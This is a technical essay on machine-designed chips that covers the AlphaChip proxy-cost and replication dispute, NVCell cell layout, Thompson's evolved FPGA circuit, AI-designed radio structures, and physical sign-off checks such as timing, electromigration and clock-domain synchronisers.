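Two designs are too few to establish a general law. If the score had nothing to do with slack, six placers would still produce a correlation as strong as BlackParrot's, in either direction, about 6% of the time. BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is also an extreme case. The same calculation gives about −0.37 for Ariane at 7 nanometres, −0.26 for MemPool at 12 and +0.03 for BlackParrot at 12. None of these five results suggests that a better score meant better timing when the layouts came from different placers.

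The problem is clearest in the human layouts, which had the worst proxy cost in seven of the nine cases but the best or joint-best total slack in six.

### Why the score and the timing disagreed

The way the score adds up partly explains the BlackParrot result. The human and annealing layouts had the same estimated wirelength, 0.054 on the score's scale, so the difference in proxy cost came entirely from density (1.158 for the human layout, 0.711 for annealing) and congestion (1.260 and 0.936). Annealing had spread the components out more evenly. But the human layout still routed without breaking any design rules, and it used 25.9 metres of wire compared with annealing's 28.9. The score had penalised the human layout heavily for crowding that the routing software could handle.

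The rank correlation between score and slack depends heavily on the weights. For the same six BlackParrot layouts, it would be about +0.14 with the 2021 weights of 0.01, assuming the three components are on the same scale in both versions. With the default density weight of 1.0, it would be −0.94, slightly worse than with the 0.5 that the outside researchers used, so their choice didn't create the mismatch. Mirhoseini and colleagues had themselves found that weights affect timing. When they varied the congestion weight on one design, 0.1 gave the best balance of wirelength, congestion and slack.

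Changing the weights can't solve the whole problem, because an extra millimetre of wire raises the score by the same amount whether its signal has time to spare or is already late. A placer can therefore lower the score by shortening thousands of unimportant wires while lengthening a few that are critical for timing. Still, on BlackParrot, the length of the routed wires was a better guide than the score, and that length had a rank correlation of about +0.71 with total slack.

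The proxy cost may be more useful for choosing between layouts from the same method. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nanometres. The proxy cost varied little, from 0.934 to 0.965, but total slack ranged from −59.9 to −355.0 nanoseconds. The run with the lowest proxy cost also had the best slack. When the nine runs are ranked from best to worst on each measure, the correlation between the rankings is about +0.87. For ten annealing runs on the same design, it is about +0.43.

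The results from a larger sample were less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of the same design, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, using Kendall correlation, which is calculated from pairs of layouts. The correlation between proxy cost and total slack was 0.090, which means the layout with the better proxy cost also had the better slack in only about 55% of pairs. Proxy cost was a better predictor of routed wire length, ranking about 70% of pairs correctly.

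Goldie and colleagues had criticised the 2023 version of this test, which used Ariane at 45 nanometres and gave a Kendall correlation of 0.048 for total slack. They point out that it covered one old technology and excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. Excluding the worst layouts tends to weaken a correlation, although a design team would usually have discarded those already. Goldie and colleagues also argue that machine learning often uses scores that correlate only weakly with the real goal, as when a language model learns by guessing the next word. The comparison is reasonable for training, but it doesn't justify accepting a finished layout on its score, so engineers still need to finish several promising layouts and measure them.

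### The overall results

Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human experts remain better than AlphaChip. Annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and one version of AlphaChip or the other had the best in the remaining three. Annealing also produced less routed wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases. Human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six large cases, which were BlackParrot and MemPool in each technology.

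Some of their results favour AlphaChip. They report that the pre-trained version had better total slack than annealing in six of nine cases, but the correct count is at most five, because annealing did better in four cases in their detailed figures. The pre-trained version also had better total slack than Cadence's placer on some designs, including Ariane at 45 nanometres, where it scored −52.2 and Cadence's placer scored −196.5. It used less wire than the human experts on Ariane at both 7 and 12 nanometres.

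An engineer who cares most about timing could therefore prefer AlphaChip to annealing on some of these designs, even though annealing usually had the better score. But for a company that already has a licence, Cadence's placer would probably be a stronger alternative to AlphaChip than annealing is, because it produced less wire than AlphaChip in every case.

AlphaChip also needed much more computing. Pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, as Google's paper did. Annealing used 896, Cadence's placer about 2.6 and RePlAce 0.3. AlphaChip's run took 64 hours, while Cadence's took 20 minutes and the human experts took less than 12 hours per design. These figures weaken the claim that AlphaChip saves time. The extra computing may matter little to Google, which has plenty of processors and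 could easily justify the cost for a chip it makes in large numbers.

AlphaChip was also less predictable. With the same version, machine, design and random seed, it could learn successfully in one run and fail in the next. Annealing always gave the same layout for a given seed. Across different seeds, annealing's total slack on Ariane at 7 nanometres averaged −93.7 nanoseconds, compared with −160.0 for AlphaChip trained from scratch.

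This variation is another reason for caution about the BlackParrot table. Each machine-made layout in it comes from one run chosen from several possible runs, and a different seed might have changed the ranking.

### The dispute over the method

The first challenge came from Google employees, whose 2022 paper, "Stronger Baselines", reported that an improved version of simulated annealing outperformed AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the paper and dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, one of its authors, who sued for wrongful dismissal. Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee at Google had found that the paper's experiments didn't support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing.

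In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that it was investigating the performance claims in the original AlphaChip paper, which it had published. It also retracted an accompanying commentary by Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego researchers, because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. A year later, the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by the Google team with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor who wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". This supports their position that they did nothing improper, but it doesn't show that their method beats every rival.

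Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a long critique in *Communications of the ACM* in late 2024. He accused the Google team of choosing favourable benchmarks and weak competing methods, and pointed out that the six-hour figure left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues deny misconduct and say he gives no evidence for it. They also say he failed to disclose that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", one of the studies he was reviewing, and that he was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software. ACM, the magazine's publisher, later attached an expression of concern to the critique, saying it was investigating the article's content and "transparency of disclosure". The notice was still there in 2026.

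The other participants have interests too. Google sells access to the chips that AlphaChip helped design, and Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded Ricursive, a company that applies AI to chip design. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip reportedly beat. His San Diego group's study also depends on Cadence software, and Cadence gave permission to publish the scripts. The group has published its data and code, however, so anyone with the right software can check the results.

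Goldie and colleagues' main technical complaint was that the group's 2023 conference paper had not run AlphaChip properly. The revised study changed most of the points they raised:

| | Google's 2021 paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
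| Training length | Until improvement stopped | Too short, according to Google | Twice the suggested length |
| Technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The most important complaint was that AlphaChip had been tested without pre-training, even though it is supposed to improve with experience. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing a Go program that has not been trained on any games. In Google's experiments on Ariane, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it achieved in 6 hours with pre-training.

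Cheng and colleagues found a smaller benefit from pre-training. On their three versions of Ariane, the pre-trained and untrained systems took about the same time to reach a good layout. On an enlarged version of Google's own Ariane test, with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded with pre-training. The pre-trained run took 189 hours, while annealing took 10 hours to find a layout with a better score and 12% less estimated wire.

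The difference in computing power probably explains little of the result. The San Diego researchers used eight graphics processors, half as many as Google, but they cite a 2022 paper by Google engineers that recommends eight. They also ran AlphaChip on Google's public version of Ariane and got a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 from Google's own run. This is good evidence that they ran the program correctly.

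Critics wondered how much of the credit for AlphaChip's results belonged to commercial software, because Google's process used rough cell positions from that software before AlphaChip started. Tests without those positions have largely removed this concern. Goldie and colleagues left them out for one TPU block and saw almost no change. The San Diego group reported in 2023 that the positions shortened wires by up to 10%, but in the revised study AlphaChip did about as well without them.

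Two of Google's objections are still partly valid. First, the open 7-nanometre technology is only a model, and a TPU block may present problems that Ariane doesn't. Second, Google pre-trained the released network on TPU blocks, so it may help most with new TPU blocks, which outsiders can't test without Google's private designs. AlphaChip did worse on Ariane when Cheng and colleagues pre-trained it on altered versions of Ariane than when they used Google's network.

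The revised study also leaves out a later improvement to the method. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jiang, Songhori and colleagues switched to a better program, DREAMPlace, for placing the clusters of standard cells, and compared the result with other academic placers on public benchmarks. Google now recommends this version. Cheng and colleagues tested the original method to assess the claims in the *Nature* paper, so their results may understate what a company could achieve with AlphaChip today. They tried the newer version on three designs but published those results separately.

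Cheng and colleagues reported that no independent team had published a successful replication of the 2021 results by November 2025. None appears to have done so since. A team at Google did replicate them before the company released the code. In 2026, Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of chip-design software hadn't really worked. He would know what Synopsys has tried, but the company also competes with AlphaChip.

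### Whether to build the layout, and whether to adopt the method

A design team deciding whether a particular layout is safe to build needs different evidence from a company deciding whether AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. Much of the argument doesn't separate these two decisions.

Whether annealing could have done better hardly matters for the first decision. AlphaChip only chooses where the macros go. Conventional software then places the cells, and in Google's first production use, an outside company did the detailed routing and built the clock tree. A rounded layout has to pass the same physical sign-off as a rectangular one. If optimizing the proxy cost has produced a poor layout, it will usually miss its timing target. Engineers will see that in the timing report and can reject the layout or repair it. Problems that the sign-off checks don't model well are more dangerous,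 but they can affect human layouts too.

Google has put dozens of AlphaChip layouts into TPUs and run the chips in its data centres for years, which is stronger evidence of safety than it has offered for AlphaEvolve's circuits. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements. Such caution makes it less likely that Google accepted inferior layouts to support its research, as Markov suggests it might have.

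As with AlphaEvolve, though, deployment doesn't show that the method beats its rivals. The TPU team could have been right to choose AlphaChip's layouts over its own engineers' even if another program would have produced better ones. Google's blind study compared AlphaChip with commercial software, but only with the versions available in May 2020. On the public designs, the best current evidence favours Cadence's placer for wirelength and human experts for timing on most of the larger designs. Google may well be right that AlphaChip does better on TPU blocks, since Google trained it on similar ones.

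A company with its own designs can settle the question at moderate cost. It could give AlphaChip, annealing, a commercial placer and its own engineers the same few blocks, with the same clock target and time limits. It should run AlphaChip and annealing with several seeds, take every promising layout through routing, and compare slack, power and wirelength. The proxy cost can help decide which layouts to route, but it should not count in the final comparison. The layout's shape should not count either, unless an engineer can name a problem that the measurements would miss.

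## Checking physical behaviour, and what the models leave out

Engineers compare floorplans using calculated slack and power figures, because no chip exists yet to measure. Software derives these figures from models of transistors and wires, which the foundry (the company that runs the chip factory) fits to measurements of its own silicon. A design can pass every physical check and still fail if it depends on something the models describe badly.

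The risk depends mostly on what the machine could change. A search that only rearranges standard cells and macros stays close to the conditions for which the foundry calibrated its models, but one that draws its own metal shapes or designs circuits without a clock may not.

### One timing path at two corners

Timing analysis starts with the individual cells. Engineers simulate each cell's delay for a range of input signals, from fast-switching to slow, and a range of loads, meaning the wires and gates the cell drives. They repeat this at every corner and store the results in tables. The analysis program then looks up the delay of each gate along a path and adds them all to the delays of the wires.

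Suppose a machine-designed adder sits between two registers that share a one-nanosecond clock. The delays below are invented but realistic. Setup time is how long a register's input must be steady before the clock ticks, and the clock allowance covers small variations in when the tick arrives.

| Part of the path | Average corner (ns) | Slow corner (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| First register | 0.08 | 0.11 |
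| Adder gates | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Wires | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Setup time | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Clock allowance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Slack | +0.24 | +0.01 |

The slow corner combines slow transistors, a low supply voltage and the worst temperature, which is usually the hottest but can be the coldest when the voltage is low. The path only just passes at this corner. Transistors on the same chip also differ from one another, so engineers add a margin. Here the margin is 5% on the first three rows, which adds 0.044 nanoseconds and makes the path miss its target by 0.034 nanoseconds. Faster cells that cut the adder's gate delay from 0.65 to 0.60 nanoseconds would let the path pass with a little under 0.02 nanoseconds to spare.

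The analysis also checks for signals that arrive too early, mainly at the fast corner. Suppose a signal takes 0.06 nanoseconds to reach the next register, the clock tick arrives there 0.05 nanoseconds late, and the register needs its old input for another 0.02 nanoseconds after the tick. The new value then arrives 0.01 nanoseconds too soon and can corrupt the old one. Slowing the clock would fix a late signal but not an early one, so early signals are much harder to work around in a finished chip.

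This arithmetic works for any adder, whether or not it is a named design, as long as its cells operate within the range of their tables. An odd design might make one gate drive a much larger load than usual, which could take it outside that range. Timing programs report loads above the permitted limit, so a reviewer should check that nobody has waived those warnings. The method also assumes that every path runs from one register to another. If a circuit feeds its output back into its own input with no register in between, the path has no end, and the program has to cut the loop somewhere before it can calculate a delay.

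A search like PrefixRL's, which saves area wherever there is spare time, will leave many paths with almost no slack, so more of them could turn out too slow. If 1,000 paths each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being too slow, 63% of chips would have at least one failure. Real paths share much of their variation, so the true figure would be lower, but a reviewer should ask how many paths are close to the limit as well as how slow the worst one is.

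### Voltage drop and wire wear

Voltage drops as current flows through a chip's power wiring. If a busy region draws 2 amps through 0.015 ohms of wiring, its voltage drops by 0.03 volts, or 4% of a 0.75-volt supply. Gates slow down when their voltage falls, and the slow corner assumes a certain drop. Suppose the voltage at the adder falls 3% below the level the corner assumes, and each 1% adds 1.5% to the gate delay. The register and adder gates then take about 0.034 nanoseconds longer, and the path that had just passed fails by about 0.015 nanoseconds.

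Software can accurately calculate the resistance of the power wiring from the drawn layout, even if the layout is strange. The current is harder to predict because it depends on how many cells switch and when. Engineers often assume an average rate of switching or record it from sample programs. In an irregular adder, signals can reach the same gate at quite different times, making it switch several times before it settles. An average taken from older adders may then be too low. A search that rewards short wires may also pack busy cells together. The remedy is to simulate the finished gates, with their real delays, on the most demanding work the chip will do.

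Current also wears wires out. Moving electrons gradually push metal atoms along, a process called electromigration, until the wire thins and breaks or a build-up of metal touches its neighbour. Engineers commonly estimate a wire's lifetime with Black's equation:

lifetime = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(E ÷ kT)

J is the current density (current per unit of cross-sectional area), T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The foundry finds A, n and E by running test wires hot, at high current, until they fail. If n is 2, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, warming the wire from 105°C to 115°C roughly halves the lifetime.

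The foundry turns this into a maximum current for each width of wire, based on a target lifetime that is often about ten years. The limit applies to machine-drawn wires too, provided the team has estimated their current and temperature correctly. A cluster of busy cells may run hotter than the limit assumes, and an unusual junction between wires may differ from anything the foundry tested. A chip that passes ordinary tests when new could still fail in its eighth year, so engineers have to age some samples quickly with heat and high current.

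### Shapes and connections

The foundry sets each design rule, such as the minimum gap between wires, with a margin so that shapes still print properly when the process drifts a little. But no list of rules can cover every combination of shapes, so a layout can obey them all and still contain a pattern that prints badly. Foundries therefore also keep libraries of known bad patterns and simulate how light will pass through the mask.

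An unusual layout is more likely to contain a pattern that nobody has tried. Modern processes limit this risk by allowing much less variety, and on many layers the wires must all run in one direction at fixed spacings. A layout made from approved cells and macros, such as AlphaChip's, also contains few new shapes at the smallest scale, where printing is hardest.

The layout-versus-schematic check compares the drawn circuit with the netlist. It tests for an exact match and estimates nothing, so it needs no margin, and it applies the same test to strange and familiar arrangements. But it covers only the connections that the netlist lists. Neighbouring wires also affect each other through their electric fields, and timing software estimates that effect separately, as a change in delay or a brief disturbance on the wire.

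### Checking the rules during the search: NVCell

A machine has the most freedom to draw new shapes in the cells. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) describes the Nvidia system that lays out standard cells and checks manufacturing rules as it searches. A cell has two rows of transistors, one of the type that pulls an output up to 1 and one of the type that pulls it down to 0. Every cell in a library has the same height, so a cell can be made smaller only by making it narrower.

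NVCell first places the transistors by simulated annealing, a method also used as an alternative to AlphaChip. It flips, swaps and moves transistors and connection points, and scores each arrangement on its width, how hard it looks to wire, and any technology constraints it breaks. NVCell pairs the transistors of the two rows and orders the pairs at the same time. Older programs often did the pairing first, which could lock in a bad pairing.

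The program estimates how hard a placement is to wire by drawing a horizontal line for each connection, from its leftmost terminal to its rightmost, and counting how many lines cross each position. If three connections span columns 1 to 4, 2 to 3 and 3 to 5, all three lines cross column 3. Some placements with few crossings still couldn't be wired because a terminal had no way up to the lowest metal layer, so the researchers trained a neural network on the results of real wiring attempts. It predicted the outcome correctly for over 92% of the test circuits, and NVCell completed another 9.5% of the cells with it. The network is slow, so the program uses it only in the last steps.

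Annealing could take more than an hour on a complicated cell. The team also trained a reinforcement-learning placer on annealing's results, and it ran in seconds. On cells outside its training data, it matched annealing's width 84% of the time, and its cells were 1.3% wider on average.

A genetic algorithm then does the wiring. It keeps many candidate layouts, combines pieces of the better ones and has a conventional router fill in missing connections. A second learning agent then repairs rule violations on the lowest metal layer, where the rules are hardest to satisfy. It adds small pieces of metal one grid square at a time, which can, for instance, lengthen a wire that is too short to print reliably. The agent receives a small penalty for each step and a large reward for clearing violations. Ren and colleagues trained it on a single flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit, and it worked on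 every other cell they tried. A violation usually depends only on the shapes nearby, and the same local patterns turn up in many cells.

A separate program called Sticks checks each layout and reports the violations, so nobody had to rewrite the rules as equations for the agent. NVCell can produce bad layouts and relies on the checker to catch them, unlike PrefixRL, which can produce only correct adders. The search might exploit any gap in the checker, as with AlphaEvolve's evaluator, so a careful team would run the foundry's own full check on the finished cells, preferably with different software.

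Ren and colleagues tested NVCell on more than 1,000 cells from an industrial library, all with a single pair of transistor rows. Over 92% of the layouts passed both the design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks. Of those, 15% were narrower than the library's version, fewer than 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. The comparison somewhat overstates NVCell's advantage, because the original designers hadn't made every cell as narrow as possible. The 2021 results cover width and rule violations but not speed or power.

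In 2026 Dally made the more ambitious claim that one graphics processor now does ten months of a team's work overnight. That is 12 seconds per cell, assuming 3,000 cells and a ten-hour night. In 2021 most cells took between a few seconds and a few minutes on a multi-processor server, and the largest took a couple of hours, so the program would have to be much faster now for Dally's figure to hold. PC Gamer quotes him telling the audience that Nvidia was "up to NVCell 2 or 3 now". *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, another account of the talk, adds that the new cells match or exceed human-designed ones in area, power and speed.

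Neither account gives the number of cells that engineers still had to repair. A follow-up to NVCell, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), acknowledges that automated layout "still struggles" with complex storage cells. Its method uses a language model to suggest which transistors belong together. On a set of storage cells in a 2-nanometre process, this reduced area by up to 19.4% and produced 23.5% more layouts that passed the checks. Nvidia may have solved the remaining problems by 2026, but a team planning to rely on such a system should ask how many cells fail and which ones, because a handful of difficult flip-flops could take up much of the time saved on simple gates.

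Engineers calculate new timing figures for each new cell, so an odd-looking NVCell layout is less worrying than it might seem. They extract the layout's resistance and capacitance, simulate it at every corner and build a new timing table. The transistor model used in those simulations is harder to recalculate. A transistor's speed depends slightly on what surrounds it, and the foundry measured that effect on a limited set of arrangements.

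### A circuit that used what the models leave out

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search with almost no rules. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose gates and connections the user sets by loading a pattern of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

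A designer would normally time the incoming wave with a clock, but Thompson provided none and allowed no parts outside the chip. The circuit could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's logic cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds. It had to distinguish waves whose periods were about 100,000 times longer than that response time.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one configuration of the corner. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. A circuit scored highly if its average differed a lot between the tones. The program kept the best string unchanged and recombined and mutated the others, favouring high scorers. Each test took five seconds and the whole run took two to three weeks.

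Even this simple score took care to get right. The search had failed when Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the measurement so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. Without this calibration, tiny measurement effects gave such useless circuits scores high enough for the search to get stuck on them.

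Halfway through, the circuit produced output waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The gates were acting as fast analogue amplifiers, with continuously changing voltages, although the chip's makers had designed them to switch between 0 and 1.

Thompson then traced every path that could lead to the output to find which cells mattered, which ruled out about half of the corner. Next, he fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 working cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these severely damaged the circuit, even though its own output wasn't connected to anything. Two other signals did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power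 wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

The circuit worked throughout the ten-degree range of temperatures it was exposed to during the search, centred on about 31°C. At 43°C, with a light bulb beside the chip, its output for the 10-kilohertz tone began to flicker. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, its output for the 1-kilohertz tone did the same. The circuit's only measure of time was the delays of its own components, which change with temperature.

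Thompson's 1997 paper doesn't report a test on a second chip, although retellings sometimes say that the circuit failed on other chips. Thompson moved the circuit to a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect behaviour. He expected trouble on other chips, and proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

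Later measurements suggest he was right to worry. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator into four FPGAs of one modern type. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, so the fastest chip was almost 6% quicker than the slowest. A clocked design can tolerate a difference of that size because its engineers have already checked it at a slow corner and a fast one, but a circuit that uses gate delays to measure time has no such protection.

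Whitley and colleagues also evolved an oscillator, scoring each circuit by its pulse count over one second. The best circuit reached the target count, but its pulses were unevenly spaced, which the score did not measure. In later measurements, its frequency was off by as much as 100 hertz.

Engineers would notice a circuit like Thompson's in an ordinary chip-design process. It has no clock and many feedback loops, so timing analysis could not produce a meaningful result. Synthesis software would probably delete the cells whose outputs go nowhere, and the circuit would stop working. By contrast, PrefixRL's adders and the arithmetic circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified in 2025 consist of conventional digital logic, so engineers can check them with conventional tools.

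### Why analogue circuits have no equivalence proof

An equivalence proof relies on every digital output being exactly 0 or 1, and on a finite number of inputs at each clock tick. An analogue output changes continuously and can take any voltage. Two copies of the same amplifier never behave identically, so an engineer can check only whether they are close enough, and has to decide how close, for which input signals and over what temperature range.

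Researchers can prove limits of this kind for some small analogue circuits, but the proof applies only to the equations that model the circuit. Those equations contain measured values and leave out whatever the engineer considered unimportant. A proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit would have left out the unconnected cells, and so would have described a circuit that didn't work.

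Thompson explains why engineers rarely face this problem in digital design. A complete description would need equations for the electrical and electromagnetic behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon. Designers instead divide a system into parts they can understand separately and restrict how the parts affect one another. Wide voltage margins and a common clock are two such restrictions, and they allow a checker to treat a group of transistors as a logic gate.

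### Radio circuits that a machine drew as pixels

Designers of radio-frequency circuits can't use that simplification, because at very high frequencies the shape of the metal determines what the circuit does. A 100-gigahertz signal has a wavelength of roughly 1.5 millimetres inside a chip's insulating layers. A metal structure half a millimetre across is about a third of a wavelength wide, and a bend or gap in it can change which signals pass. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from a group at Princeton University, explains that designers usually start from a known type of structure and adjust its dimensions.

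In work published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras started from random patterns instead. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an account of their research, describes how they divided each structure into a grid of squares, each either filled or empty. The smallest structures had 10 by 10 squares and the largest had 25 by 25. A structure 300 micrometres wide has 15 squares on each side, which allows about 5 × 10⁶⁷ patterns.

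Calculating how one pattern will handle radio signals requires a slow electromagnetic simulation. The researchers ran many of these and trained neural networks to predict the results from the pattern alone. Their search started with 4,000 random patterns, kept those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, altered them at random and repeated the process. It designed a 300-micrometre structure in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The six minutes presumably don't include the simulations that produced the training data.

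A design chosen in this way can carry errors from two sources, because the network approximates a simulator and the simulator approximates a chip. Choosing the best of thousands of predictions makes the network's errors more serious, because the top-ranked design is often one whose performance the network has overestimated. Running the full simulation on the finalists exposes those errors, but only measuring a real chip also exposes the simulator's errors.

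The researchers had a handful of the designs manufactured, and the chips performed about as well as the networks had predicted, although the account doesn't give the size of the differences. Uday Khankhoje, one of the researchers, said the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". This is better evidence about physical behaviour than Google has given for AlphaEvolve's circuits, because the team measured finished chips and compared them with a prediction, but it covers only the designs they chose to build.

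The group has since moved on to complete amplifiers, which strengthen a signal before it reaches the antenna. Its 2025 conference paper, *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs with Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 gigahertz. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the work at Princeton, wrote that one layout looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code", according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. The article also reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. That comparison comes from the designers. Because amplifier design involves trade-offs, a reviewer would want to see all three figures for the same chip at the same frequency.

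The Princeton paper *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* says that accurate predictors can be hard to train when a design doesn't follow a template, though it argues that the right modelling approach can deal with this. For a different amplifier, *A D-Band InP Power Amplifier Featuring Fully AI-Generated Passive Networks* reports a prediction error below 0.5 decibels at the target frequency of 130 gigahertz. An error of 0.5 decibels is about 12% in power. If a signal passed through three networks, each with an error of that size in the same direction, the total error would be about 41%. The reported figure also applies only at 130 gigahertz, and an unusual shape may behave quite differently a few gigahertz away.

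### What to measure on a test chip

A machine-designed adder that uses approved cells doesn't need a test chip just because it looks strange. The ordinary sign-off checks still work if its paths run between registers, its gates stay within the range their tables cover, and the team uses switching figures from the new circuit.

New cells need measurements. Engineers often connect many copies of a cell in a ring that oscillates, calculate the cell's average delay from the frequency, and compare it with the simulated delay over a range of voltages and temperatures. Storage cells need a separate test of how low the voltage can go before they lose their contents. Engineers can also use large arrays of cells to find shapes that satisfy every rule but print badly once in a million times. The factory's routine tests for faulty chips would discover this design weakness much later. A company can often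 put these test structures on a shared wafer or in a spare corner of another chip, which costs far less than a failed product.

Analogue and radio designs with unfamiliar shapes always need measurements on more than a few chips. If ten randomly chosen chips all work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 chips without a failure. Chips from a single wafer also went through the same process on the same day, so they may all have benefited from the same favourable conditions. Foundries can deliberately make some wafers with slower or faster transistors, and the team may learn more from a dozen of those chips than from a hundred from an ordinary wafer.

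The most useful result is the difference between measurement and prediction, rather than the number of chips that pass. If new cells run 3% slower than simulated on every chip and at every temperature, engineers can correct the tables and use the cells. If the error varies from chip to chip and nobody can explain why, the circuit probably depends on something the model leaves out, and the team has no sound basis for deciding how much margin to add.

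## Deciding which broken conventions matter

An unfamiliar design can pass its proofs and physical checks yet break rules that experienced engineers follow. Some of those rules no longer serve a purpose, while others prevent failures that the checks would miss. A reviewer can usually tell them apart by finding out why engineers adopted each rule.

### Rules that stand in for a measurement

Engineers can get a good idea of a regular adder's speed and size before anyone has built it, which they can't do with the irregular eight-bit prefix adder described earlier. But a team can now prove that the irregular adder works and calculate its delay from the finished layout, so a familiar pattern would add little to what they know about its correctness or delay.

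Breaking a rule of this kind is acceptable once someone has measured the quantity the rule stood in for. The search program's own score, the proxy cost, isn't enough, because the floorplans that scored best on it sometimes had the worst timing.

A rule can also have more than one purpose. Designers avoid notches between macros because wires are hard to fit there. If the router has connected everything without violations, the notch has done no harm so far, but it may leave no room for an extra wire if someone later has to fix a bug. Before waiving a rule, a reviewer should ask what other purposes it serves.

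### Rules that cover what the checks leave out

Many chips have several clocks, and a signal that passes between them needs special treatment. *ViTAD* (2025), which uses language models to repair timing faults, describes a faulty circuit in which a signal called irq_active went straight from registers on the processor's clock to registers on a separate debug clock. The language model failed to identify the cause of the fault.

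The two clocks have no fixed relationship, so eventually the signal changes just as a debug register samples it. The register can then hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time, which engineers call metastability. One part of the debug unit may read the signal as 1 while another reads it as 0.

The usual protection is a synchroniser made of two registers in a row, both on the receiving clock. The first may hover, but it has most of a clock period to settle before the second copies it. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) calls this the most widely used method for single signals. Engineers estimate how often it will fail with a standard formula:

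average time between failures = e^(t ÷ τ) ÷ (W × f × d)

Here t is the time available for settling, τ measures how quickly the register settles, and W is the width of the risky period around each clock tick. The clock ticks f times a second and the signal changes d times a second. Suppose τ and W are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 gigahertz and the signal changes a million times a second. If a single register has 0.4 nanoseconds to settle before other logic needs its value, the circuit fails about once every seven hours on average. With a second register, the first has 0.9 nanoseconds to settle, and the average time between failures rises to about 55 million years.

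A search that rewards small, fast circuits may delete the second register, because doing so saves area and one clock tick of delay. The resulting chip could fail several times a day and still pass three checks. Ordinary simulation would miss the problem because it treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1. An equivalence check would pass if it allowed the output to arrive one tick earlier. The timing program wouldn't report anything either, because engineers usually tell it to skip paths between unrelated clocks.

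People make this mistake too. *Fourteen Ways to Fool Your Synchronizer* (Ginosar, 2003) reviews synchronisers that designers had "optimized" until they no longer worked. Even long testing may not reveal such a fault. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) opens with the story of a spacecraft that ran through a year of tests without a glitch before its power supply started smoking.

Numbers need more care than single signals. When a four-bit counter goes from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), all four bits change at once. If each bit has its own synchroniser, some may arrive a tick before others, and the receiver could briefly read 15 or 0. Designers avoid this with a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by one bit. The receiver then reads either 7 (0100) or 8 (1100). A search that swapped the Gray code for ordinary binary would save a few gates but bring the fault back.

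Software can enforce some of these rules. *Arch* (2026) presents a hardware description language in which every clock signal carries a label for its domain. The compiler rejects code that connects two domains without a synchroniser or a suitable buffer, so a team using it doesn't have to rely on a reviewer to notice the crossing.

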